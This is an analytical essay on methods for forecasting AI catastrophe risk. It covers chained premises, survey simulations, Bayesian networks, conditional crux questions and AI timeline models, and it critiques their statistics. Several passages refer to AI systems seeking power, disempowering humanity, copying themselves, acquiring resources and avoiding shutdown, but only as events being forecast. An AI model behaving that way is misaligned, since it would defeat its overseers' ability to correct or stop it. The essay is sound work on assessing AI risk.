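The superforecasters also answered questions that did not use the six premises. They gave a 40 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would arrive by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplied together, these give a 2.4 percent chance of both, compared with 1 percent from the six premises.

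The chain may have pushed the forecasters' answer down, but differences between the questions could also explain the gap. The second pair allows another 130 years for the catastrophe and counts any catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, including those outside Carlsmith's chain. The pairs also start from different events. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some powerful tasks, which helps explain why the forecasters gave it an 80 percent chance by 2070 and AGI only 40 percent.

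These estimates could all be consistent, because the 1 percent covers only catastrophe by 2070 through the six premises, and the rest of the 2.4 percent could come from later catastrophes and other routes. The answers therefore don't show that the superforecasters were incoherent, or that the chain lowered their estimate. Quoting the 1 percent as their overall probability of an AI catastrophe is still misleading, because it leaves out everything after 2070.

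A clean comparison would have forecasters estimate the probability of the same event by the same date both directly and by multiplying the probabilities of the premises. Good Judgment came close in its survey, asking forecasters whether their multiplied estimate differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. But a forecaster who has just multiplied six numbers to get 1 percent may find it hard to say what she would have answered otherwise.

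### How to tell the two biases apart

When a chained estimate is lower than a direct one, the chained estimate could be too low or the direct one too high. To find out which, researchers need to test both methods on events whose outcomes they will learn.

Researchers could choose several hundred questions that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether a bill will become law or a drug will reach the market. They would randomly assign some forecasters to estimate each probability directly and others to estimate it through a chain of three or six stages. If events estimated at 10 percent through chains happen 25 percent of the time, the chained estimates are too low, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The direct estimates are too high if events that forecasters put at 25 percent happen only 10 percent of the time. Both could be true, in which case the best number lies between the two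 estimates.

Another test measures only conditioning. Forecasters estimate the later stages in advance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, and then again if the earlier ones do succeed. Other news will also affect the second set of answers, but over many questions its effects should roughly cancel out. If the probabilities usually rise, people aren't updating enough when they only imagine success. Silver's forecast is one such case, but Yudkowsky picked it because it had gone wrong.

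Kaufman asked for more examples on both sides and offered one. Businesses often estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the share who complete each step, and he reports that this works much better than guessing the final figure. But a business can measure each share from thousands of earlier visitors, and no similar record exists of societies dealing with power-seeking AI. The experiments on breaking estimates into parts, described in the section on the Navy trial, had mixed results.

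The conditioning test may eventually be possible for the AI premises too. In the 2021 estimates, the probabilities of the last four premises multiply to 9.9 percent for Carlsmith, 1.7 percent for Garfinkel and 63 percent for Kokotajlo. Each should give that probability of catastrophe after accepting that APS systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them, if they learn nothing else relevant. Asking all the reviewers again at that point would show whether they had imagined that world correctly in advance.

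## Simulations built from many people's answers about AI risk

Multiplying a group's median answers ignores how far its members disagree. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, Bates used the whole spread of answers by running a version of Carlsmith's six-step chain 5,000 times with different people's numbers. The essay's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 1.6 percent, while the Future Fund, the grantmaker that ran the contest, had put it at 15 percent. Bates also concluded that the true risk was more likely than not below 3 percent.

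### The survey and the simulation

Bates recruited 42 people through the blog Astral Codex Ten and two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers take a strong interest in AI risk. Fourteen of the 42 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions were conditional on someone inventing AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Because the contest was about AI that escapes control, Bates added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately use AGI to cause.

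| Step, assuming the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
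| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six, by multiplication | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Catastrophe, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

For each of the six steps, the simulation picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers, which usually came from several different people. Just over half of the 5,000 results were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were 50 percent or higher.

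The results lean low because a single draw of 0.05 limits the result to 5 percent, however high the other answers are.

### Two people, six stages

The procedure has a serious flaw, which is easy to see in a survey of two people. Anna gives each of the six stages a probability of 0.9, so her overall risk is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. Ben gives each stage 0.1, so his overall risk is one in a million. The average of their overall risks is about 27 percent.

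Now draw each stage separately from the pooled answers. All six come from Anna in only one of the 64 equally likely combinations.

| Stages drawn from Anna | Share of simulations | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| 2 or fewer | 34.4% | Less than 0.01% |

The average is now 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent, which matches the essay's headline figure only by coincidence. In 89 percent of simulations the risk is below 1 percent, although half of the people surveyed put it at 53 percent. Almost all the simulated forecasts mix Anna's answers with Ben's, producing forecasts that neither of them believes.

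The simulation has discarded the correlation between each person's answers. For two numbers x and y that vary together, the average of the product is

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x,y)

where E means the average and cov(x,y), the covariance, measures how far x and y tend to be high or low together. With only two stages, the average of Anna's 0.81 and Ben's 0.01 is 0.41. Independent draws give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the missing 0.16 is the covariance.

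Whether to keep the correlation depends on its cause. Anna may give higher answers at every stage because she expects AI to advance too fast for anyone to react, which would affect several stages at once. Her answers should then stay together. If she is just pessimistic by temperament, mixing her answers with Ben's could remove a bias. Always drawing answers independently means assuming that temperament is the cause, without any evidence.

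### How much the mixing changed the result

Bates acknowledged that the method was very fragile if the steps were correlated, and called this the strongest argument against it. In reply to critics, Bates published the correlations between the respondents' answers. These correlations were higher than chance would produce, but mostly involved the alignment step, so Bates thought the general result would still hold.

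At a reader's suggestion, Bates also ran a better check, multiplying each respondent's own six answers together and comparing the results with the simulation. The figures below all come from the same survey.

| Method | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Draw each step from a random person | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Mixing people's answers cut the simple average by almost half, though missing answers may account for a little of the difference. Bates considered the reduction tolerable in an estimate that was uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

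Mixing different people's answers also spread a few very low ones across many forecasts. Ten of the 42 respondents, or 24 percent, gave at least one step a probability below 10 percent, for 19 such answers in total. If the simulation draws the answer for each step separately, at least 37 percent of its forecasts will include at least one of these low answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the headline estimate rose from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent. So roughly four low answers per question account for much of the finding that AI risk is small.

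### The choice of average

The table also shows that the choice of average mattered more than the mixing. The essay's 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, you convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds, take the nth root for n forecasts, and convert the result back to a probability.

This average gives extra weight to answers close to 0 or 1. For forecasts of 50, 1 and 0.01 percent, it gives 1 percent, while the simple average is 17 percent. For forecasts of 50, 99 and 99.99 percent, it gives 99 percent, while the simple average is 83 percent. The same formula could therefore raise the averages for single steps, where many answers were high, and lower the average of the final results, most of which were low.

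There is a reasonable case for using it to pool forecasts of the same event. It did better than the simple average in two large comparisons, and it accounts for the difference between 99 and 99.99 percent. But the essay treats each simulated result as the risk in a world we might live in, and probabilities across possible worlds have to be averaged in the ordinary way.

Suppose you win a bet if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2 or 98 percent of the time, and you think both equally likely. Your chance of winning is then either 1 or 49 percent, which averages to 25 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives 9 percent, and anyone who used that figure would turn down good bets. By the same reasoning, the simulation implies a risk of 9.65 percent, not 1.6 percent. When the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages,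 so no simulation is needed to get this estimate. Bates checked this and got 9.74 percent.

The essay borrows its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when there ought to be many civilisations. The answer to their question depends on the spread of possible values as well as the average. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy has 10 billion civilisations or none besides ours, the average would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50 percent chance of finding nobody. The AI simulation produces probabilities, and for these the average is enough. If a coin toss decided whether the risk was 3 or 33 percent, the overall risk would be 18 percent.

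### Disagreement between people and one person's doubt

The spread in the simulation measures how much the respondents disagree, not how unsure each of them is. Suppose one respondent thinks a step is roughly a coin toss, while another thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard, so that the step has a probability of either 0.01 or 0.99. If both write 0.50, the survey records the same answer for each.

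If everyone thought like the second respondent, the survey would show no spread and the simulation would return the same risk every time, even though every respondent believed the true risk was either very low or very high. If instead 42 people were each sure of a different number, the spread would be wide, but none of them would feel any doubt. The finding that we probably live in a low-risk world therefore describes disagreement among 42 people, and it applies to the world only if that disagreement happens to match what is unknown about AI.

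A person's uncertainty about her own answers should not change her overall estimate. If she has answered the conditional questions properly, each answer already averages over the possibilities she has in mind, and the product of her answers is her probability of catastrophe. Replacing each answer with a range that has the same average does not change the average of the product. It widens the spread and lowers the median, because a few high results balance many low ones.

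The spread is still useful to funders. Bates argued that they should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, since the best policies for the two cases differ. That advice is sensible however the simulation handles correlations. In the survey, the self-described experts differed from the full group mainly on whether people could contain an AI system that was seeking power, so that may be a useful question to study.

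### The MTAIR network

Bates expected a larger project to supersede the survey. David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) introduced an attempt to map how the main hypotheses in the debate about AI catastrophe depend on one another, and to turn the map into software. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the result, which builds on a literature review, discussions with experts and an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

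A network can represent a shared cause that a forecaster using a chain has to account for mentally. For the last section's example of three failures, a network would have a node for society's carelessness with an arrow to each failure, and the software would calculate the 26 percent chance that all three occur.

In 2023 the project released a working model of AI risk, built in the visual modelling program Analytica, with about 150 linked objects. Users can change the numbers online, in the Chrome or Edge browser. The model has three parts:

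- **The detailed argument** is Carlsmith's chain of six premises, with the user's own probabilities and those of Open Philanthropy's reviewers.
- **The outside views** place AI risk among similar claims, such as past predictions of human extinction or of revolutionary technologies. The user judges how strongly each comparison supports the risk.
- **The weighting** combines the two into a single probability. The user decides how much each reviewer and each line of argument should count.

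With the example settings in the modellers' walkthrough, the six premises give a risk of 0.37 percent, which the modellers say many AI safety specialists would consider extremely optimistic. The modellers report a median of 9.15 percent for the reviewers, which seems to be the product of the reviewers' median answers to each premise. For the nine reviewers in the last section, multiplying the median answers gives 9.6 percent, while multiplying each reviewer's own six answers and then taking the median gives 3.5 percent.

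The model also fits a smooth curve to the reviewers' answers for each premise and draws from the six curves independently. So it discards the same correlations as Bates's simulation, even though it is a network. The modellers say that the true correlations are probably not zero but that the model cannot represent them. They take the combined curve to mean that about 10 percent of experts put the risk above 17 percent. But two of the nine reviewers (22 percent) do, and both put it at 30 percent or more.

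However, the modellers explained why Bates's low estimate was misleading. When they started from Carlsmith's probabilities and gradually widened the uncertainty around each one, the median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the average hardly moved. They also noted that the effect reverses if the argument lists what humanity needs to survive. If Anna and Ben's six stages were safeguards that all had to work, independent draws would put the average risk of catastrophe at 98 percent, compared with 73 percent from averaging their two conclusions.

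The modellers call their work a starting point, not a definitive model. The model's only detailed argument is Carlsmith's, and they would like to add one in which survival requires several things to go right. Participants at a workshop on the model found that the trillion-dollar disaster in Carlsmith's fourth premise didn't fit stories in which AI systems gain power slowly and legally, and they wanted more weight on the outside views. Changing the weights is easy, but no data show which weights are right, so the final probability depends heavily on the weights the user chooses at the last step.

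### Extracting networks from texts

Building such networks by hand is slow. Meyer's chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that each MTAIR model took 200 to 400 hours of expert work. Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents AMTAIR, a program that has language models build the networks.

AMTAIR first has a language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, list the events in a text and the influences between them. It then generates a question for every probability the network needs, and the language model answers from the text where it can and otherwise infers a plausible value. An event with three possible causes needs eight conditional probabilities, one for each combination of causes. AMTAIR extracted 23 events and 29 influences from Carlsmith's report and generated more than 100 questions. Carlsmith had estimated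 only six probabilities, so the language model supplied most of the numbers in the network.

The probabilities in the published excerpt from this network are inconsistent. Human disempowerment has a probability of 0.208, and catastrophe has a probability of 0.95 if disempowerment occurs and 0 if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, catastrophe must then have a probability of about 0.20, but the excerpt gives 0.05. Carlsmith's overall estimate is 0.05, and the product of his probabilities for the first three premises is 0.208, so the language model may have assigned a correct number to the wrong event.

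Even the thesis's small test case contains an error of this kind. Rain has a probability of 20 percent, and a sprinkler runs 1 percent of the time when it rains and 40 percent when it doesn't, so the sprinkler should run 32.2 percent of the time overall. Meyer's chapter *AMTAIR* instead gives 44.8 percent for the sprinkler and 32.2 percent for wet grass. It describes the probabilities as coherent, and each pair of true and false values does add up to 1, but they would still do so with the two figures in the wrong places.

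A program could avoid the problem by storing only the conditional probabilities and calculating the rest. This would guarantee a coherent network, like Carlsmith's chain, but in the excerpt it would change the risk from 5 percent to 20 percent without showing which number was wrong. It would be better to keep both numbers and flag any conflict for a person to check against the text.

The extracted numbers are harder to check when the author gave none. Meyer had two people extract a network by hand from a paper on how near-term AI could add to existential risk. They agreed closely on the events and influences, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, because phrases such as "may intensify" don't correspond to any particular number. Each person took four to six hours, while the program took less than two minutes. The thesis leaves a full comparison of the program's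 output with human work to future research.

In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, Meyer accepts that exact figures can create false confidence, and recommends using ranges and testing which numbers matter. Meyer's own policy example shows how hard that advice is to follow. Meyer assumes that mandatory safety certification would be 80 to 90 percent effective at stopping the deployment of misaligned systems, and finds that it would cut the risk of catastrophe from about 5 percent to 1.2 percent. As with Gordon and Hayward's underground trains, the result mostly restates the modeller's assumptions.

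The language models in the thesis are now well out of date, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes in copying numbers. But they still couldn't recover a probability that the author never had in mind, so someone has to ask the author for it.

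## Forecasting Research Institute studies of conditional questions about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asks people directly for the kind of conditional probability that Meyer's program had to infer from texts. In two studies, its researchers asked many questions such as "If a certain event happens by 2030, what is your probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100?" They call the earlier event a crux if learning whether it happened would change the person's answer.

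### One column of a cross-impact matrix

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in an earlier tournament.

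The catastrophe in question was human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of its probability was 25 percent and the skeptics' was 0.10 percent. The table gives some of the groups' median answers about nearer events.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens |
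|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

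In a cross-impact matrix, these answers would fill only the catastrophe column. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes the approach as asking many conditional questions that share an "ultimate question".

The participants gave quick forecasts on 33 nearer events. A full matrix of those events and the catastrophe would need 34 × 33 = 1,122 conditional judgments, while the single column for the events' effects on the catastrophe needs only 33. But the column doesn't show how the nearer events affect one another. Rosenberg and colleagues note that AI is more likely to be able to write and release new AI systems in a world where evaluators find power-seeking behaviour. A participant who raises her estimate of the catastrophe's probability for each event separately may be counting much of the same evidence twice, so the effects can't be added together.

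### Eight weeks of argument

Participants debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each summarised the other's views and looked for possible cruxes. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the researchers turned about 11 of the best into questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They examined four questions more fully, spending about an hour on each. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

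By the end, the median was 20 percent among the concerned participants and 0.12 percent among the skeptics. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments or the public had responded to AI, not because of anything the skeptics had said. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and regulators were starting to take an interest.

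Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. They differed more about what would follow, and when. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the concerned group's median probability was 40 percent and the skeptics' was 30 percent.

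This agreement is limited. The skeptics put the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of people before 2100 at 1 percent, while the concerned group put it at 32 percent.

### How to score a question

To compare cruxes, the researchers calculated each one's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. Write C for the nearer event and U for the catastrophe. The value is

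P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

where D measures how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

D is zero if the probability doesn't change. An event that would change a forecaster's mind completely can still score low if she thinks it almost certainly won't happen.

Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a probability of 20 percent and the nearer event 30 percent, and would raise catastrophe to 40 percent if the event happened. The researchers calculated her probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, instead of asking her for it. They used the law of total probability, which gives (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.40)/0.70, or 11.4 percent. With natural logarithms, the question's value is 0.30 × 0.105 + 0.70 × 0.026, or about 0.05. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.50,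 so the question's value is 10 percent of the maximum.

Real questions scored much lower. Among those resolving by 2030, the concerned group's best question was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates, with a median score of 2.4 percent. The skeptics' best question was whether the typical superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5 percent or more, which scored 1.2 percent. Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted, so these results give little indication of which facts would persuade either group. Questions on several popular subjects, including faster economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems, scored zero for the median member of both groups.

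Participants' individual top questions scored higher, with a median of 5.3 percent in the concerned group and 9.5 percent among the skeptics. These figures are probably too high, because the largest of several dozen hurried estimates tends to be an overestimate.

### The question that best explained the disagreement

The question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown narrowed the gap between the groups the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael.

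| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the pair's probabilities for the finding into a single probability of 22.2 percent. They report that learning the answer would remove about 5 percent of the disagreement, using a logarithmic measure. In percentage points, the expected gap after learning the answer is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7, a reduction of 1.0 point. The published reduction is 1.2 points, apparently because the researchers applied the percentage from the logarithmic measure to the gap in points.

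Even this small reduction depends on the combined probability. A coherent forecaster can't expect an answer to move her estimate in a particular direction, because her current estimate is the probability-weighted average of the two she might end up with. Using Yael's own 31.5 percent, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7, the same as the current gap. The expected gap narrows only if the finding is less likely than she thinks. Blake and Yael would then agree slightly more because Yael had become less worried, while Blake would hardly have moved.

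Learning the answer to a single question in 2030 may not be enough to resolve a disagreement about 2100. Better questions may also exist, and Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to find them.

### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding such questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then each named the event that would change their estimate the most, among those with at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an early date, often 2030. Assuming that event had happened, they named another for a later date, and usually a third. The researchers draw the resulting chain of warning signs as a tree with a branch for each outcome.

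Staff turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters, all skeptical about AI risk, spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these answers and other rankings to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts, most of them much more worried, each answered a random selection, so each question got only four to six expert answers.

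| Event | Superforecasters' average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, their money or the internet by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap by 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system for seeking power by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

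The experts learned most from a question about alignment, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms. With so few participants, no difference between two questions within either group was statistically significant. Most of the 3.6 percent in the first row comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a probability of 0.5 percent but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. The other seven answers average about 0.5 percent.

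The study's main result is that its questions for 2030 were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The comparison favours the study because most of its questions had passed a filter based partly on the same superforecasters' quick answers, whereas the website questions only had to be popular. McCaslin and colleagues also acknowledge that the websites weren't aiming for informative questions. Even the study's 2030 questions averaged only 1.2 percent of the maximum possible informativeness. The interviews probably do produce better questions, but they take a lot of expert time.

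In a follow-up, seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four of the best questions. They estimated the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. They therefore judged directly how the events combine, which a single column of a cross-impact matrix doesn't show. Their estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times its current level if all four warning signs appeared, and 0.3 times if none did.

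Those multiples are relative to an overall risk of 0.94 percent. The researchers averaged the probabilities of the 16 combinations and the estimates of extinction separately before multiplying them, so the figure mixes different people's answers, as Bates's simulation did, and doesn't exactly represent any one person's view.

### When the parts don't add up

The forecaster in the earlier example gave 20 percent overall, 30 percent for the nearer event and 40 percent if that event happened. If she had also said 18 percent if it did not happen, her overall probability should have been 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.18 = 24.6 percent, not 20. She would have to change at least one answer, and her choice of which to change would make a large difference to the question's score.

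| Answer changed to restore coherence | From | To | Question's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe overall | 20% | 24.6% | 4.7% |
| The nearer event | 30% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe if it happens | 40% | 24.7% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 18% | 11.4% | 10% |

Both studies calculated the fourth number instead of asking for it, so they in effect used the last row, which has the highest of the four scores in this example. The scores range from 0.6 to 10 percent, a wider spread than the one between most of the real questions, so a ranking could depend heavily on which of her answers was careless.

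With three answers, a conflict is detectable only when the missing number would have to be below 0 or above 1. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 observations, 2 percent of the total, as incoherent. That low rate is weak evidence of coherence, since the forecaster above would have passed. McCaslin and colleagues programmed their survey to check that P(C) × P(U|C) was no higher than P(U), which is the upper limit that Gordon and Enzer used. If an answer failed, the survey asked the forecaster to revise it, and the researchers followed up on any that still failed. They report that forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent conditional estimates.

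Asking for the fourth number would have added only one question per event and would have exposed conflicts like this one. The researchers could also have used it to average out some of the error, as in the 1996 experiments with business students.

### Whether people update as they said they would

A conditional forecast is useful as a warning sign only if the forecaster would change her estimate by about as much as she predicted. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates within weeks because of the political response to AI. This early evidence only hints at a problem, because general political attention is not the same event as a specific law.

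The stated updates also changed when people spent more time on them. One question was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe if this happened was 37 percent after ten minutes' thought and 17 percent after about an hour. Participants had first seen the event as one of the worst possible signs but later found it mildly reassuring, perhaps because they had begun to think about how society would respond. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

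Most of the questions resolve in 2030, but one asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems, and on any ordinary reading it already has. The concerned group had given this a 10 percent chance and the skeptics 20 percent. Their answers imply that it should hardly change their forecasts of catastrophe. The concerned group's median forecast was 20 percent if AI solved such problems and 24 percent if it didn't, and the skeptics' medians were 0.12 and 0.10 percent. A new survey could check whether their forecasts have changed as little as they expected.

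The earlier tournament, held in 2022, offers a better test of accuracy. Its superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts expected this in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, earlier than either group expected. *You On AI Field Guide's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports from a scoring that September that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to AI benchmark results that occurred. These errors count against the skeptics' judgment of near-term progress, but they don't settle how likely extinction is.

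Between July 2023 and the follow-up in early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters in the conditional trees study raised their estimates of the probability of extinction, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months, or the exercise of thinking through scenarios, may have caused the increases, but neither explanation links them to a particular crux.

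McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying participants again as the questions resolve. *Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial-collab* lists every participant's conditional forecasts from the adversarial collaboration under an alias, so researchers could compare the update each person predicted with the one they actually make. Dozens of questions will resolve together, which will make this comparison difficult. Yael said what she would think if evaluators found dangerous abilities, but not if a war had also broken out and the alignment researchers had become more optimistic. Without estimates for combinations, almost any change of mind in 2030 could be consistent with what she said in 2023. The conditioning test suggested in the section on Carlsmith's estimate would avoid this problem if it used a few questions that resolve soon and at different times.

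### Conditional questions about policy

The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to work with such questions. *Metaculus' Conditional Trees (2024)* invites the public to forecast extinction with and without each of four warning signs. The institute says its current work also includes expert panels on AI progress and the use of conditional forecasts to identify the most promising policies.

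The problem of Gordon's two readings also arises in policy forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues think that most of their participants treated a nearer event as evidence about the rest of the world in 2030. On that reading, a forecaster might give a higher risk of catastrophe if AI regulation passes, because governments would be more likely to pass it if AI had become alarming. She could still believe that the regulation itself would make people safer. An official choosing a policy needs the causal answer, so researchers have to ask what would happen if the government adopted the law in the world as it is now.

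## The AI 2027 and AI Futures timeline models

The AI studies described so far address whether something will happen, such as a catastrophe by 2100. The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, asks when AI systems will be able to take over AI research from people. Its models link quantities, such as a company's computing power and the speed of its research, and pass each stage's output to the next, instead of multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events. As with Carlsmith's chain, applying the product rule can't reveal a mistake, and the error from a wrong growth rate also gets larger with every simulated year.

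Two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had reviewed Carlsmith's report and given the two highest risk estimates in the table of reviewers.

### The April 2025 model

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The host of AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes the story from the numerical forecasts in its appendices. The main forecast was for a "superhuman coder", an AI system as productive as a company would be if it had 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its current best one and working 30 times as fast.

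The forecasters estimated the date in two ways. The first extended the trend in AI time horizons measured by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models. METR gives coding tasks to AI systems and to skilled people, and a system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. The second method started from the date when AI would reach the top of a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each remaining gap between passing tests and doing the job. Both methods allowed for AI speeding up AI research.

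With median settings, the model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Kokotajlo's own median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, so the scenario moved faster than either expected.

A second model covered the steps from superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI and how much AI would speed up the work. If a step would take people four years and AI makes research eight times as fast, the step takes six months.

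### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timeline model, based partly on its code. The main target was a version of the trend in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together take only nine times as long:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

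If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, however short it is today. The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) from three starting points.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 66 months | 38 months |
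| 1 second | 96 months | 43 months |

An AI system that could manage only one-second tasks today would reach the forecast milestone just 16 months after one that could already manage an hour's work. The forecast therefore depends much more on the shape of the curve than on what AI can do today. titotal added that the curve fitted past time horizons badly.

The critique also questioned the formula for how much AI speeds up research on the way to full automation. In the method based on tests, the authors fitted a curve to past scores but used their own guess for when AI would reach the top score. A graph they had shared widely did not show the curve the model used.

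Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found a few mistakes and some poor explanations. They promised to fix most of them and paid a $500 bounty, but disputed the other criticisms. In their view, a forecaster should include an important factor even if nobody has data on it, and may adjust a fitted curve by judgment. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

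The modelers reasonably argue that the time-horizon trend must bend upward at some point if an AI system ever beats people at tasks of every length, because such a system would have an infinite time horizon. But the forecast date depends on when the bend starts and how sharp it is, and the argument doesn't establish either.

Six months later, the AI Futures Project conceded two more problems. The program had a bug in how it interpolated AI's effect on research between the present and the superhuman coder. The model also left out diminishing returns to software research. The authors had assumed, without realising it, that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast, although each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

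### The three stages of the December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Software that needs half the computing power for the same result doubles effective compute. Two milestones divide the forecast into three stages, all of which use the same formulas.

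The first stage ends with an automated coder, a system that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. This is a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. The model starts from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess at the time horizon an automated coder would need. It then adjusts the trend for possible slowdowns in computing power and hiring, and for AI's contribution to research.

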